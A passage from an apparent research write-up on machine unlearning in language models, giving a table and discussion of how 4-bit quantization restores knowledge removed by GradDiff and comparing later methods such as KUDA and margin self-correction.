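| Model | Bits | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 42.2 | 64.4 | 53.9 |
| Original | 4 | 36.2 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 0.7 |
| GradDiff | 4 | 24.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Ascent | 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding restored much of what GradDiff had removed. It also restored knowledge that GradDiff was meant to keep but had destroyed, which suggests that rounding undid most of the edit. The forgetting caused by plain ascent persisted after rounding, but plain ascent had already ruined the model.

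Mishra and Mehreen propose a remedy that pushes the model's logits on forget examples at least a set distance from their original values. They say it preserves forgetting when the model is rounded to 4 bits, but their results on the news articles don't support this. Verbatim recall after rounding ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 across ten settings, so even the best setting barely improved on GradDiff's 24.4.

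Other recent methods hold up better. *KUDA* (2026), which changes a model's internal representations, kept hazardous knowledge suppressed at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of utility at 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), verbatim recall of the news articles rose 4.7 points, to 5.8, after 4-bit rounding. Knowledge of the articles rose 9.4 points, to 28.8, which is still below the 33.1 that Huang and colleagues reported for a retrained model on the same benchmark.
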